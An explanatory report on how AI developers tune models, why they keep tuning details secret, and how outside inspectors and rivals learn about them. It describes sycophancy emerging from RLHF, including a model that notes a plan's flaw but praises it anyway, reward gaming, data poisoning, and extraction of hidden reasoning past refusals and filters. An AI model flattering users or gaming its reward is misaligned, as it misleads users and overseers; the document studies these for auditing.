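# Competitive secrecy about how AI models are tuned, and outside inspection of deployed systems

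## What is tuning, and what does inspecting it involve?

A large language model is a neural network that writes by repeatedly predicting which fragment of text comes next. Developers build one in two phases. During pretraining, the network learns to predict text from an enormous body of writing, and it picks up grammar, facts and much else. In the second phase, called post-training or tuning, the developer trains it further to answer questions, follow instructions, decline some requests and keep to a certain tone. Tuning accounts for much of the difference between a raw text predictor and an assistant such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude.

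Companies compete on tuning and keep most of the details secret, partly so that rivals cannot copy them. This secrecy also shuts out people such as researchers and regulators, who want to know why a model behaves as it does. In an external inspection, people who do not work for the developer examine a model or the files that document its tuning. How much they can learn depends on how tuning works and on which traces of it remain in the finished model.

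### From text predictor to assistant

A freshly pretrained model may answer a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common in the text it learned from. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) briefly describes how the company turns such a model into ChatGPT. The company first uses supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate a broad set of ideal responses written by humans or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which it gives the model a prompt, assigns each response a score, called the reward signal, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

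For mathematics or code, a program can check the answer and supply the score. No such program exists for tact or helpfulness, so developers collect preference data, which are judgements by people or models about which of several answers is better. They train a second network, the reward model, to predict those judgements, and its predictions serve as the score. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) presents supervised fine-tuning followed by preference tuning as the typical sequence. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, adds that developers often skip preference tuning when they train models to reason or to carry out tasks with software tools, because a program can check the results.

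Real pipelines can be much longer. In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe an eight-stage pipeline that their team ran at Amazon. It began with supervised fine-tuning, went through reinforcement learning on reasoning, coding, instruction-following and three kinds of tool use, and ended with RLHF. Each stage started from the checkpoint, or saved copy of the model, that the previous stage produced. RLHF came last because a model in training can find ways to raise its score without doing what its developers wanted, and a judge of open-ended quality is easier to fool than a test that runs the model's code.

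Developers also write down the behaviour they are aiming for. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, and Anthropic publishes a constitution for Claude. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the document "an interface, not an implementation", meaning that it describes the behaviour the company wants but leaves out the exact training recipe. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) wrote *Claude's Constitution* primarily for the model itself, and Anthropic uses the text directly in tuning. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*, Claude uses it to produce training material, including sample conversations and rankings of possible responses. Both companies warn that a model's actual behaviour can differ from the document.

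### How a model learns to flatter

Suppose a developer wants a friendlier assistant. It hires annotators to compare pairs of answers and tells them in its guidelines to prefer the one that is "warm and supportive". One prompt contains a weak business plan. One answer praises the plan, and the other points out that it loses money on every sale. Sixty percent of the annotators choose the praise, although nobody at the company asked for flattery.

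The reward model has to turn those votes into scores. Under a standard method, the Bradley–Terry model, the odds that annotators prefer one answer to another equal *e* raised to the difference between the two scores. Odds of sixty to forty are 1.5, so the praise ends up scoring about 0.41 higher than the criticism (0.41 being the natural logarithm of 1.5). Reinforcement learning then pushes the model towards high scores, while a penalty holds it near its starting point. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work through the mathematics of this step. In the ideal case, the tuned model's probability of giving answer *y* to prompt *x* follows the rule

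new(y | x) ∝ old(y | x) · e^(β · r(x, y))

where r is the reward and β measures how hard the training pushes. For the business plan, this means that training multiplies the odds of praise by 1.5 to the power β. If the model praised such plans one time in five before, it does so 27 per cent of the time at β = 1, 65 per cent at β = 5 and 94 per cent at β = 10. The annotators leaned only slightly towards praise, and strong training turned the lean into a habit. The starting point matters too: a model that almost never praised bad plans has very little for the training to multiply.

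Those numbers are invented, but there is good evidence for the mechanism. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions, added a user's mistaken belief to each, and generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. They scored the answers with publicly available reward models, and agreement earned the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts. When the researchers had a model write several answers and kept only the top-scoring one, agreement rose with the number of attempts on those prompts and fell on the rest. Flattery is therefore a common but not inevitable result of preference tuning. The bias seems to start with people. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) reviews earlier studies of existing preference data, which found that annotators are more likely to prefer a response that matches the user's views.

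After OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model in April 2025, the model began to flatter users, validate their doubts and fuel their anger. The update had added a reward signal based on users' clicks on thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial separately but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping the flattery in check. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged flattery at the time.

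### What a tuning record contains

A model that flatters users may have learned to do so from a guideline given to annotators, from users' clicks, or by imitating another model that flattered. The outputs could look much the same in each case. An inspector could tell these causes apart using the tuning record, which is the data, instructions, reward signals, intermediate models, test results and decisions that document how a developer tuned a model. Only part of this record leaves a trace in the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model writes.

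| Part of the record | In the flattery example | What survives in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised examples | Sample answers that open with a compliment | Their influence, and sometimes passages the model can recite |
| Behaviour specification | A page on tone | The same, if the developer trained on the text |
| Annotator guidelines and preference data | "Warm and supportive"; the sixty-to-forty vote | An indirect effect only; the documents stay in company files |
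| Reward signals and their relative importance | The reward model's scores | An indirect effect only; the reward model is a separate network |
| Checkpoints | Copies from before and after RLHF | Nothing separate; later training overwrites earlier weights |
| Test results | A rise in praise between two checkpoints | Nothing |
| Decisions | A memo that approves the launch anyway | Nothing |

A model can retain text from its training in surprising detail. Late in 2025, Richard Weiss got the newly released Claude Opus 4.5 to recite a long description of its core values. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, reports that Amanda Askell of Anthropic quickly confirmed that the document was part of Claude's training, and that the company later published the full constitution. Questioning the model can't recover a launch memo, because the memo never passed through the network.

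The Amazon team's report gives an idea of how much a full record would contain. Chang and colleagues list the 17 public datasets behind their 9.01 million supervised examples and report removing 4,187 examples for possible overlap with test questions. They also name the models, including DeepSeek-R1, that wrote many of the responses in those datasets. Training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model is called distillation. A team can do this by training on a public dataset that contains such outputs, without running a "teacher" model itself.

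Their checkpoints are also informative. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, the model scored 67.8 per cent after the stage that trained it as a coding agent and 65.6 per cent when it was finished. Someone with only the finished model would see the second score and not know that it had been higher earlier in training.

### The system prompt

The system prompt strongly influences a model's behaviour but is not a form of tuning. It is text that the operator of a service supplies to the model along with the user's messages. It might set a tone or list the available tools. The operator can rewrite it at any time without changing the model's weights.

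The April 2025 episode shows the difference. Late on the Sunday after the release, OpenAI edited the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took around 24 hours.

An inspector who catches an assistant flattering people therefore has to find out whether the behaviour comes from the system prompt or from tuning. If the cause is a line in the system prompt that calls for encouragement, deleting that line should end the flattery, but a habit from tuning will persist. A stern system prompt can also hide the habit in a model that flatters people whenever another operator uses it. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) includes the system prompt among the minimal disclosures that an outside evaluator might receive.

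### Levels of access

The usual terms for what an inspector may see come from security and software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) applies them to AI audits. With black-box access, an inspector can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs. For example, the inspector could submit hundreds of bad business plans and count how many the model praises.

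With white-box access, an inspector can read the network's weights, watch its activations (the internal activity that an input sets off) and train the model further to see what emerges. Casper and colleagues illustrate the benefit with sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its users. An inspector may worry that a model answers conservatives and liberals differently. Black-box tests can find examples of such pandering, but failing to find any proves little. With access to the activations, the inspector can check whether the user's politics are detectable in them. If they aren't, that is stronger evidence that the model does not pander in this way. Grey-box access covers the many levels between black-box and white-box. For example, a developer might share the probability of each next word but withhold the weights.

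Another kind of access, which Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box, covers source code, documentation, training data, deployment details, the results of the developer's own tests, and technical help from its staff. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, would add governance records and interviews with employees. Inspectors need this access to see the tuning record, because other kinds of access don't include it. Even an inspector with all of a model's weights can't read the annotators' guidelines without it. Inspectors still need separate access to the model to query it.

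Charnock and colleagues therefore use separate scales for access to the model, information about the model, and time allowed for the work. They also list checkpoints among the things an evaluator could query with black-box access. In the flattery case, the inspector could give the same business plans to the versions from before and after RLHF and find the stage where the praise began, without seeing any internals.

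Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues, in *Auditing AI*, compare black-box testing to crash-testing a car and think it is often more than enough, without deeper access. They point out that the same training data or procedure can produce many different models, so neither determines how the finished model behaves. This is correct, and black-box testing suits an inspector who only needs to know whether a model meets some standard. But most questions about tuning are about the choices that led to a decision, and Cen and colleagues grant that access to the trained model alone may not satisfy someone who wants to trace those choices.

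### What the inspector wants, a rival may want too

A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Much of a tuning record could qualify. *LLM Agents for Automated Post-Training via Structured Recipe Optimization* (2026) describes a tuning recipe as a set of interdependent decisions about data and training settings, which require substantial expert work and a costly round of training and evaluation for each candidate recipe. A competitor who obtained the record could skip the candidates that failed.

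With the Amazon report, Chang and colleagues published their data, reward design, stage order and stage-by-stage results so that other teams could reproduce the recipe. An inspector trying to trace a habit of flattery would ask for nearly the same information. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes the general point that, resources aside, the stronger an auditor's access, the closer the auditor comes to being able to rebuild the system from scratch. Cen and colleagues compare access to the training data, training procedure, untrained model and trained model, and judge that access to the training procedure is the most likely to expose trade secrets. Even the weakest access carries some risk, because people can distil a leading model through an ordinary query interface, as Goyal, Cen and Ho note in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026).

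The information useful to inspectors only partly overlaps with the information useful to competitors. In the flattery example, an inspector could learn a great deal from the words "warm and supportive" and the memo that approved the launch, but a competitor would gain little from them. The methods for selecting and filtering millions of training examples would tend to help a competitor more than an inspector, and Charnock and colleagues single out dataset curation as something competitors could replicate. Brundage and colleagues accept that many details relevant to safety are legitimately confidential, and conclude that independent experts should examine them under controlled terms, much as financial auditors examine a company's books. Casper and colleagues doubt that auditors would be the main source of leaks, because developers regularly try to hire each other's researchers, who may take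 more know-how to a competitor than an auditor would.

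## How much do developers reveal about tuning, and why do they withhold the rest?

In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4 with a long technical report that did not describe the training method, the data, the hardware or the model's size. OpenAI gave two reasons for withholding these details, "the competitive landscape" and "the safety implications" of such large models. The company did disclose that it had used RLHF, but it said little about the preference data or the instructions behind it.

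Only a year earlier, companies were more open. OpenAI published the instructions it gave annotators for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and Anthropic published a study showing the screen its annotators used to compare answers. Nathan Lambert's textbook on tuning, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, still uses both as examples.

Since 2023 some leading developers have said much more about how they want their models to behave, in documents such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Claude's constitution. They still say little about how they get models to behave that way, and on some points they say less than they used to.

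### What the Transparency Index found

The broadest measure of what companies disclose is an index that researchers at Stanford and other universities have published since 2023. Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) reports that Rishi Bommasani, one of the index's leaders, thought companies were becoming less transparent. The average score was 37 out of 100 in 2023 and 58 in 2024.

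*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third edition of the index, scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no criteria. Of these, 34 concern the data, computing power and methods behind a company's main model, 30 concern the model itself, and 36 concern how people use it and how the company oversees that use. Seven companies wrote their own reports. The researchers compiled the other six from public documents, with help from an AI agent that searched for anything they had missed. Two researchers scored every criterion separately and agreed 89.4 per cent of the time. Each company could then contest its result or supply more information, which raised the average score by almost ten points, but only to 40.7 out of 100.

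That fall of 17 points exaggerates how much companies changed, because the researchers had made the test harder. Of the 100 criteria, 55 were new and only nine were unchanged. In 2024, for example, a company could earn a point by clearly describing several things its model could do. In 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically optimised for during post-training. Four companies also joined the index in 2025 (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI). They scored between 14 and 32, and without them the average would have been about 49.

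Even so, some companies became more secretive. Seven of the nine companies that the index covered in both years lost points, with OpenAI falling from 49 to 35 and Meta from 60 to 31. Some of Meta's losses directly concern tuning. It had earned credit for describing its instructions for creating data, its training stages and the objective of each stage, but lost that credit with Llama 4, which it released without a technical report. Participation also fell. Stanford CRFM, the centre that hosts the project, reports in its summary *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) that 30 per cent of the companies contacted agreed to write a report, down from 74 per cent in 2024. That alone would lower scores, since companies that write their own reports can reveal things that outsiders could not have found.

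A later audit avoids the problem of changing criteria by applying the same ones to every release. In October 2026, *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) applied 24 criteria from the 2025 index to 41 releases from 17 families of models with public weights. Compared with the previous release in the same family, disclosure fell in 11 cases, rose in six and stayed level in seven. The audit covers only pretraining, so it is indirect evidence about tuning, but it suggests that stricter scoring does not fully explain the decline in the index.

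The index has no single score for tuning. Several of its criteria come close, though, and companies did better on some than on others.

| Information about the main model | Companies that disclosed it, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| The stages of development and the objective of each | Roughly half |
| Any models it derives from, including a teacher used for distillation | 7 |
| The capabilities the developer optimised for in post-training | 7 |
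| The safety measures the developer added in post-training | 8 |
| How well those measures work | 3 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the tests of those measures | 0 |
| Code for training and running the model | 1 |

Companies are fairly willing to say what they tuned their models for. Far fewer give evidence that the tuning worked, and almost none give outsiders the means to check.

The individual reports have more detail about the people and models that supply tuning data. The index scores each company on disclosing its five largest sources of new human-made data, the instructions it gave those sources, and its five largest sources of synthetic (model-generated) data. OpenAI scored zero on all three for its o3 model, and Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* lists each as "Not disclosed". Anthropic also scored zero on all three for Claude 4. According to Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic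 Transparency Report*, the company gets human-made data from its own teams and various outside vendors, and treats further details as proprietary. The scorers knew of the annotator instructions in Anthropic's older research but couldn't tell whether the company still used them.

IBM, by contrast, met all 34 criteria on data, computing power and methods, and its total of 95 is the highest in the index's history. It sells mainly to other businesses, as do the two runners-up, Writer and AI21 Labs. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers ask for this information because they take on a model's risks when they build it into their own products. Competition can therefore reward openness too, but it hasn't done so reliably. Amazon, which they also class as a business supplier, scored 39. They gave its flagship model, Nova Premier, no points for basic model information, although the Amazon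 team behind Rufus-Air published its entire tuning pipeline a few months later.

### Why human preference data stays private

Preference data is one of the least visible parts of tuning. As of 2026, Lambert writes, no open model comes with both fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it, even from the few developers who publish their code and most of their training data. The largest recent human preference datasets that developers have released with their models are NVIDIA's HelpSteer series. Nobody outside the companies knows how they balance judgements by people against judgements by other models when tuning their latest models.

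Developers withhold details about tuning partly because the data is expensive. A small contract with a data vendor costs about $500,000, and Lambert describes how such a contract works. The developer and the vendor first agree on detailed instructions, including priorities and awkward cases. Batches then arrive every week for perhaps six weeks. The team throws out much of the early data while it corrects the instructions, and it hopes to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week. Sometimes the model doesn't improve, and Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on data that never reached a final model.

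Contracts are another reason for the secrecy. Vendors' default terms often forbid customers to publish the data they buy, so a developer that wanted to release its preference data might have to renegotiate first, even if it had no competitive reason to withhold it.

It's less clear how much a rival would gain from copying a developer's tuning materials. Preference data works best when it is "on-policy", meaning that annotators judged answers from the model being trained or a close relative, because each model makes its own kinds of mistakes. A rival using the data to train a different model would lose some of the benefit. The annotators' instructions would probably be more useful, since the rival could use them to collect fresh data.

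Small details about how preference data is collected could matter a good deal to an outside inspector. Lambert mentions as an open question whether the person who writes a prompt should also choose between the answers, because people may favour answers that agree with them. An inspector investigating a model that flatters users would want to know which arrangement its developer had used, and the answer would be of limited use to a competitor.

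### The case for secrecy

Developers' main argument for secrecy is that a good tuning method costs much more to discover than to copy. Suppose a company spends $20 million trying forty recipes at $500,000 each before it finds one that works. A rival who reads the winning recipe can use it in a single $500,000 run. If rivals could always do this, the company would have less reason to pay for the search. These figures are invented, but experiments do take up a sizeable share of real budgets. IBM told the index that it spent about $10 million on Granite 3 8B, a small model, including $2 million on post-training and the experiments for it.

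Some secrets are also short enough to leak through a chat message, and a company can't take them back afterwards. Helen Toner (2026), who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, explained in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* that an insight about training may fit into a few sentences, or even one.

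The companies make the argument in similar terms. For 27 of the index's 100 criteria, Anthropic gave the same answer, that the information is proprietary and that withholding it protects "competitive advantages and intellectual property". Google went further and argued that facts that look harmless on their own can be revealing when combined. It declined to say how much computing power it had used, because a competitor could combine that number with the model's size, its architecture and a summary of its data to get "an idea of our proprietary approach". The same reasoning could apply to tuning. A list of stages might reveal little until someone combined it with the size of each dataset and the reward used at each stage.

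Developers' other argument for withholding details is security. Google said in its response to the index that details about training data could help people poison that data. An attacker who knows which websites or forums feed a model can plant text there to try to change how the model behaves. Google also warned that attackers could use technical details to reverse-engineer a model and find its weaknesses. These are reasonable grounds for withholding a list of data sources or the exact workings of a filter, but not for withholding everything. Google and Anthropic both cited security when they declined to answer other questions, yet both disclosed enough about how they protect their models from theft to earn the index's point on that question. Wan and colleagues take this as a sign that companies can describe such things in general terms with little or no loss of security.

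### The dispute over distillation

Developers worry about distillation because a rival that trains on their model's answers can benefit from their work without ever seeing a recipe.

Google uses distillation to make its smaller Gemini Flash models from larger ones. Companies mostly accept academics distilling commercial models for research, but they object when competitors do it. In her testimony in April 2026, Toner cited reports from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic that Chinese companies had distilled their models, against their terms of service. Anthropic, whose report was the most detailed, attributed more than 16 million interactions, through over 24,000 accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. That is roughly 670 interactions per account, which an ordinary business customer could easily reach. Toner warns that measures to block distillation are likely to catch legitimate customers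 as well.

Governments then took up the dispute. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation (The Next Web, 2026, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...*). Chinese officials had reportedly already defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July (Reuters, 2026, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...*). Distillation is standard and not in itself illegal, but the American companies' terms restrict customers from using it to build competing models.

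Nobody outside the companies knows how much distillation has helped. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Toner thinks distillation gives Chinese companies a real boost but is unlikely to be the main reason they keep up, and points out that it can replace only some steps in building a model. Counts of accounts and prompts can't settle the matter because they measure how hard a company tried to copy rather than how much its model improved.

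Distillation works through a model's answers, so hiding the annotators' guidelines or the launch memos does nothing to stop it. The threat gives developers a reason to look for suspicious accounts and to restrict what a model shows its users, which is partly why some of them hide the chain of thought. It is a much weaker reason to keep the tuning record from an inspector.

### How long a tuning secret lasts

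The value of a secret depends on how soon rivals work it out. Reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer, are the best-known example. OpenAI released a preview of its first one, o1, in September 2024. The company said it had trained the model with reinforcement learning and that results improved with more training and more time to think, but it kept the details of the training secret and hid the raw chain of thought from users. A little over four months later, in January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, with results comparable to o1's on mathematics and coding. DeepSeek also published R1's weights and a paper on how it had trained the model.

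In this case, secrecy protected OpenAI's public lead for about four months. Its real lead was longer, because it had the method before it released anything. OpenAI had also shown DeepSeek and other competitors that reinforcement learning could produce such a model, so they knew which approach was worth their money. That may have been the most valuable piece of information.

OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of DeepSeek distilling its models. DeepSeek's researchers later told the reviewers of their *Nature* paper that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, though they acknowledged that the web pages in its pretraining data might contain text generated by other models. OpenAI also hid o1's chain of thought, which would have made its reasoning difficult to copy directly. DeepSeek probably found most of the method itself, with an unknown amount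 of help from other models' outputs.

Four months can be worth a lot to a company in a field that moves this fast, so the economic case for secrecy holds. But it only justifies a delay, because a company has little reason to keep information from the public for years if competitors will rediscover it within months.

Having to rediscover techniques also wastes other researchers' time. The foreword to Lambert's book describes a technique that becomes routine inside a few companies and gets a paragraph in a paper. Another team then spends four months reproducing what a colleague could have explained in an afternoon. The example is only an illustration, and nobody has added up the actual waste. A full estimate would have to weigh that waste against the research that companies funded only because they expected to keep the results to themselves.

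DeepSeek has published a recipe, but it became less open about pretraining over its first six releases. Islam and Zaman gave the first three 6 out of 24 each for pretraining disclosure, and the next three 5, 4 and 3.

### Which details would help a rival

Toner opposes forcing companies to disclose information that would damage their competitiveness, but she thinks this information barely overlaps with what the public needs. In her view, the sensitive information includes a model's weights, architectural details, training recipe and full datasets. She thinks companies could safely share test results, the goals they train a model to pursue, and their reasons for thinking their precautions are good enough, perhaps with the most sensitive parts removed.

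This is persuasive, but her division leaves out much of what an inspector of tuning would want. Her sensitive list includes the training recipe, and her other list includes the goals of training. The annotators' guidelines fall somewhere between the two, because they state a goal and are also part of the method. So does the weight that a developer gives each reward signal. If one signal rewards accuracy and another rewards users' approval, the balance between them is a judgement about how the model should treat people and also a setting that the company may have paid to discover.

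These items differ in how much they could help a competitor. A tested order of training stages could save it months of experiments, while a graph showing that a model became more flattering between two checkpoints would save it very little. Google's warning about combining facts is a reason to check such items together before publication, but it doesn't justify withholding all of them.

Competitors may also have other ways to learn how a model is tuned. Toner reminds the Senate that companies with imperfect security already hold commercially sensitive material. In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messages and took details of how the company develops its technology. In April 2026 hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American developers. Researchers also carry what they know from one employer to the next. Members of the public have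 almost no way to get the same information, because they can't hire a company's engineers and won't break into its servers.

Disclosure still carries risk, because a thief has to find the right message among millions, while a public report would give the same information to every competitor at once. A fair assessment would compare the extra risk from a particular disclosure with the leaks a company already suffers, but developers who cite competition rarely say how large they think that extra risk is.

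### What else secrecy can hide

A company may also withhold information because it would look bad or expose the company to legal action. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an assessment for governments by a large group of experts, warns that secrecy can hide bad practice. The index somewhat supports this concern, though it can't prove that any particular company is hiding bad practice.

Wan and colleagues found that 12 of the 13 companies they studied published tests of what their models can do, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results alongside the model. They think this is partly because a high capability score helps sell a product, while a frank account of its risks could help someone who sues over it. They also think copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data.

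None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used to advertise its model. Training on test questions inflates a model's score, so this omission makes every published score harder to trust. The omission is also hard to justify on competitive grounds. Amazon's Rufus-Air team reported removing thousands of examples that might have overlapped with test questions, and it is hard to see how that number could help a competitor.

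The index also covers whether developers disclose how much annotators earn, where they live and what protections they have. OpenAI disclosed none of this. Anthropic described standards for workers' wellbeing but did not disclose their pay. A rival could perhaps use pay rates to lure annotators away, but low pay would be just as good a reason to withhold them.

Secrecy about synthetic data also makes the distillation dispute harder to resolve. Six of the 13 companies did not disclose which models, if any, theirs derived from. A company might withhold this to protect its method of generating data, or because it had trained on a competitor's answers in violation of that competitor's terms. Either way, the company gets a zero in the index, and outsiders can't tell which reason applies.

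A company may lose little by explaining how it tuned a model, as OpenAI's disclosure about an update that made GPT-4o flatter users shows. OpenAI published an account of the update's new reward signal, but only after users had noticed the flattery and the company had withdrawn the update. The public learned a good deal about why ChatGPT had started to praise bad ideas, while competitors learned mainly about a mistake to avoid.

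## Which behaviours reveal how a model was tuned, and how do developers suppress them?

A company can keep its annotators' guidelines and launch memos private, but it has to let customers use the model. People who use it for long enough notice a word it uses unusually often, a passage it seems to have memorised, or a mention in its reasoning of a rule that nobody in the conversation brought up. Any of these can be a clue to how the developer tuned it.

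Developers suppress some of these clues by hiding or summarising a model's reasoning, limiting what their interfaces return, filtering outputs, training models to decline certain questions, and banning those questions in their terms of service. Sometimes they do this to stop rivals from copying them. They also have other reasons, and outsiders sometimes assume a competitive motive that nobody at the company has stated.

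### What a chain of thought reveals

The chain of thought that a reasoning model writes before it answers reveals the most about how it was tuned. For example, the assistant reviewing the weak business plan might write there that the plan loses money on every sale but that its reply ought to be warm and supportive, and then praise the plan in its final answer. A user who sees only the answer might conclude that the model can't do the arithmetic, but an inspector who reads the chain of thought can see that the model found the flaw and praised the plan anyway, and would know which guideline to ask the developer for.

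A model's reasoning also reflects how it was trained. OpenAI said that reinforcement learning had taught its first reasoning model, o1, to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and try a different approach when one wasn't working. Someone with access to the raw reasoning text could count how often a model does each. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) compares reasoning recovered from several leading models, looking at how efficiently they reason, how they phrase individual steps and how they organise the whole. Such a comparison can describe the habits that tuning produced but can't identify the rewards behind them, because different rewards could lead to similar habits.

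A competitor would also want the model's chain of thought as training data. *Hidden Thoughts Are Not Secret* (2026) cites earlier work that taught smaller models to reason by training them on explanations from larger ones. A chain of thought for a mathematics problem shows the smaller model the steps that lead to the answer, which the correct answer alone would not.

Subbarao Kambhampati, an AI professor at Arizona State University, argues in VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind* that this text may not describe how a model reaches its answer at all. In several experiments, models trained on false reasoning paired with correct answers learned to solve problems as well as models trained on carefully prepared reasoning. Kambhampati also points out that reinforcement learning for recent reasoning models typically checks only the final result.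 An inspector who finds a line about staying supportive therefore has a good lead, but would still need the guidelines and training data to confirm it.

### Why OpenAI hid o1's reasoning

When OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, it hid the model's chain of thought. Willison (2024), in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, reproduces the company's explanation. OpenAI hoped to monitor the reasoning, for example for signs that a model was manipulating a user. It argued that this would work only if the model could express its thoughts freely, so the company could not train the reasoning to comply with its policies. That reasoning might be unfit for users to read, and OpenAI did not want to show it to them. The company said it had weighed "user experience, competitive advantage, and the option to pursue the chain of thought monitoring".

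Competition was therefore one of OpenAI's stated reasons, though the company didn't say how much it mattered. Willison, a software developer, took the phrase to mean that OpenAI did not want other companies to train their models on reasoning it had paid to develop, which is the natural reading. He still called the decision "a big step backwards" for people who build on these models and need to know how a model handled a complex prompt.

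The monitoring argument explains why OpenAI would leave the reasoning untrained and keep it from ordinary ChatGPT users, but not why it would withhold it from researchers willing to read something unpleasant. Competition does explain this, since OpenAI can't easily tell a researcher's account from a rival's. OpenAI has been more relaxed about gpt-oss, whose weights anyone can download. Its *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* asks services that host the model to return the raw reasoning to developers unless they opt out, but adds that OpenAI's own hosted models won't offer this "for the time being". Hiding gpt-oss's reasoning would have achieved little, since anyone running the model could read it anyway, but OpenAI evidently doesn't think that raw reasoning is always too dangerous for developers to see.

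In 2024, people using o1 through ChatGPT saw only a summary of its reasoning. Developers using the API, the interface through which software sends requests to a model, saw neither the reasoning nor a summary. They paid for the hidden text at the same rate as the visible answer, and OpenAI advised them to allow about 25,000 tokens (fragments of text) for it on suitable tasks.

OpenAI also warned people who tried to find out more. According to PC Gamer's *Please halt this activity*, users said OpenAI had emailed them to tell them to stop and threatened to cut off their access to its reasoning models. One user claimed that using the words "reasoning trace" in a prompt was enough to trigger a warning. Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer at Scale AI, got one in the chat after telling the model *not* to mention its reasoning trace. If these reports are right, OpenAI was reacting to particular phrases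 with little regard for what the user wanted. A check like that would catch curious customers and safety researchers along with anyone trying to copy the model.

OpenAI loosened its policy a little within five months. In February 2025, it began to reveal more of the reasoning of o3-mini, a successor to o1. *OpenAI now reveals more of its o3 mini models thought process* (2025) reports that the earlier summaries had sometimes been wrong. DeepSeek's R1 had shown its full reasoning, which many users liked being able to follow, and *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* (2025) argues that R1 put pressure on Western developers to open up. The timing fits. If the argument is right, competition gave OpenAI a motive to hide the reasoning at first and to show more of it later.

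### What users can see now

Google went in the other direction that spring, when it replaced the raw reasoning shown for Gemini 2.5 Pro in AI Studio, its website for developers, with summaries. Developers complained that they could no longer work out why the model had failed at a task. Logan Kilpatrick, a product manager at Google DeepMind, replied in a Google developer forum thread called *Massive Regression*. He said that very few people read the raw thoughts in the Gemini app, so summaries were better for that product. He also pointed out that Google had stopped returning raw thoughts through its API months before, so the new summaries were a gain for developers who used it. Kilpatrick accepted that developers had good uses for the raw text and said that Google could explore bringing it back to AI Studio. According to Google's *Gemini thinking*, which covers models up to Gemini 3.5 Flash,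 developers still get only an encrypted version of the reasoning and, if they ask for it, a summary.

Anthropic has changed its policy the most. In June 2025, *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* rated it the most open of the large American companies on this point because it displayed Claude's full reasoning, but Anthropic had just begun to cut back. According to its *Extended thinking*, the Claude 4 models return a summary, although at first the company shortened only the longer chains of thought. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, no setting now returns the raw text. A separate model writes the summaries, and on the newer models developers receive one only if they request it. Anthropic says that summarising keeps the benefits of reasoning while "preventing misuse", and that omitting the summary lets the answer start sooner.

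OpenAI now does much the same. Its guide for GPT-6.2 Astra says the API does not expose raw reasoning. Developers can request a summary, but may have to verify their organisation first.

All three companies also send developers an encrypted copy of the reasoning, which the developer's software returns with the next request so that the model can pick up where it left off. The encryption has not always kept the reasoning secret. In *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) recovered hidden reasoning from models by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, even though the companies train their strongest models to refuse to disclose it and filter outputs for passages that match it.

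The companies have since tightened the limits on the encrypted copies. OpenAI discards them when they move to another organisation or to a less capable model, and describes this as one of its "safeguards against distillation". Since GPT-6.2 it has also discarded them when someone has edited the earlier part of the conversation. Anthropic has introduced a similar check, which it explains in *Preserved thinking*. The check first applied only to accounts opened on or after 31 August 2026, because Anthropic saw the most distillation-related abuse among new accounts. On Fable 5.2 it applies to everyone. Anthropic acknowledges that developers also have legitimate reasons to edit a conversation, such as shortening a long one, and some have had to rewrite their software.

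Privacy is another reason for these limits. Developers often post logs of their work online without being able to read the encrypted reasoning inside. Panfilov and colleagues examined 315,320 pieces of such reasoning and found 367 items of personal information and 182 credentials, including passwords. For some of its latest models, Anthropic also allows only the account that created a piece of reasoning, or a linked account, to use it. It says this rule helps protect private information and hinders distillers whose accounts it has banned.

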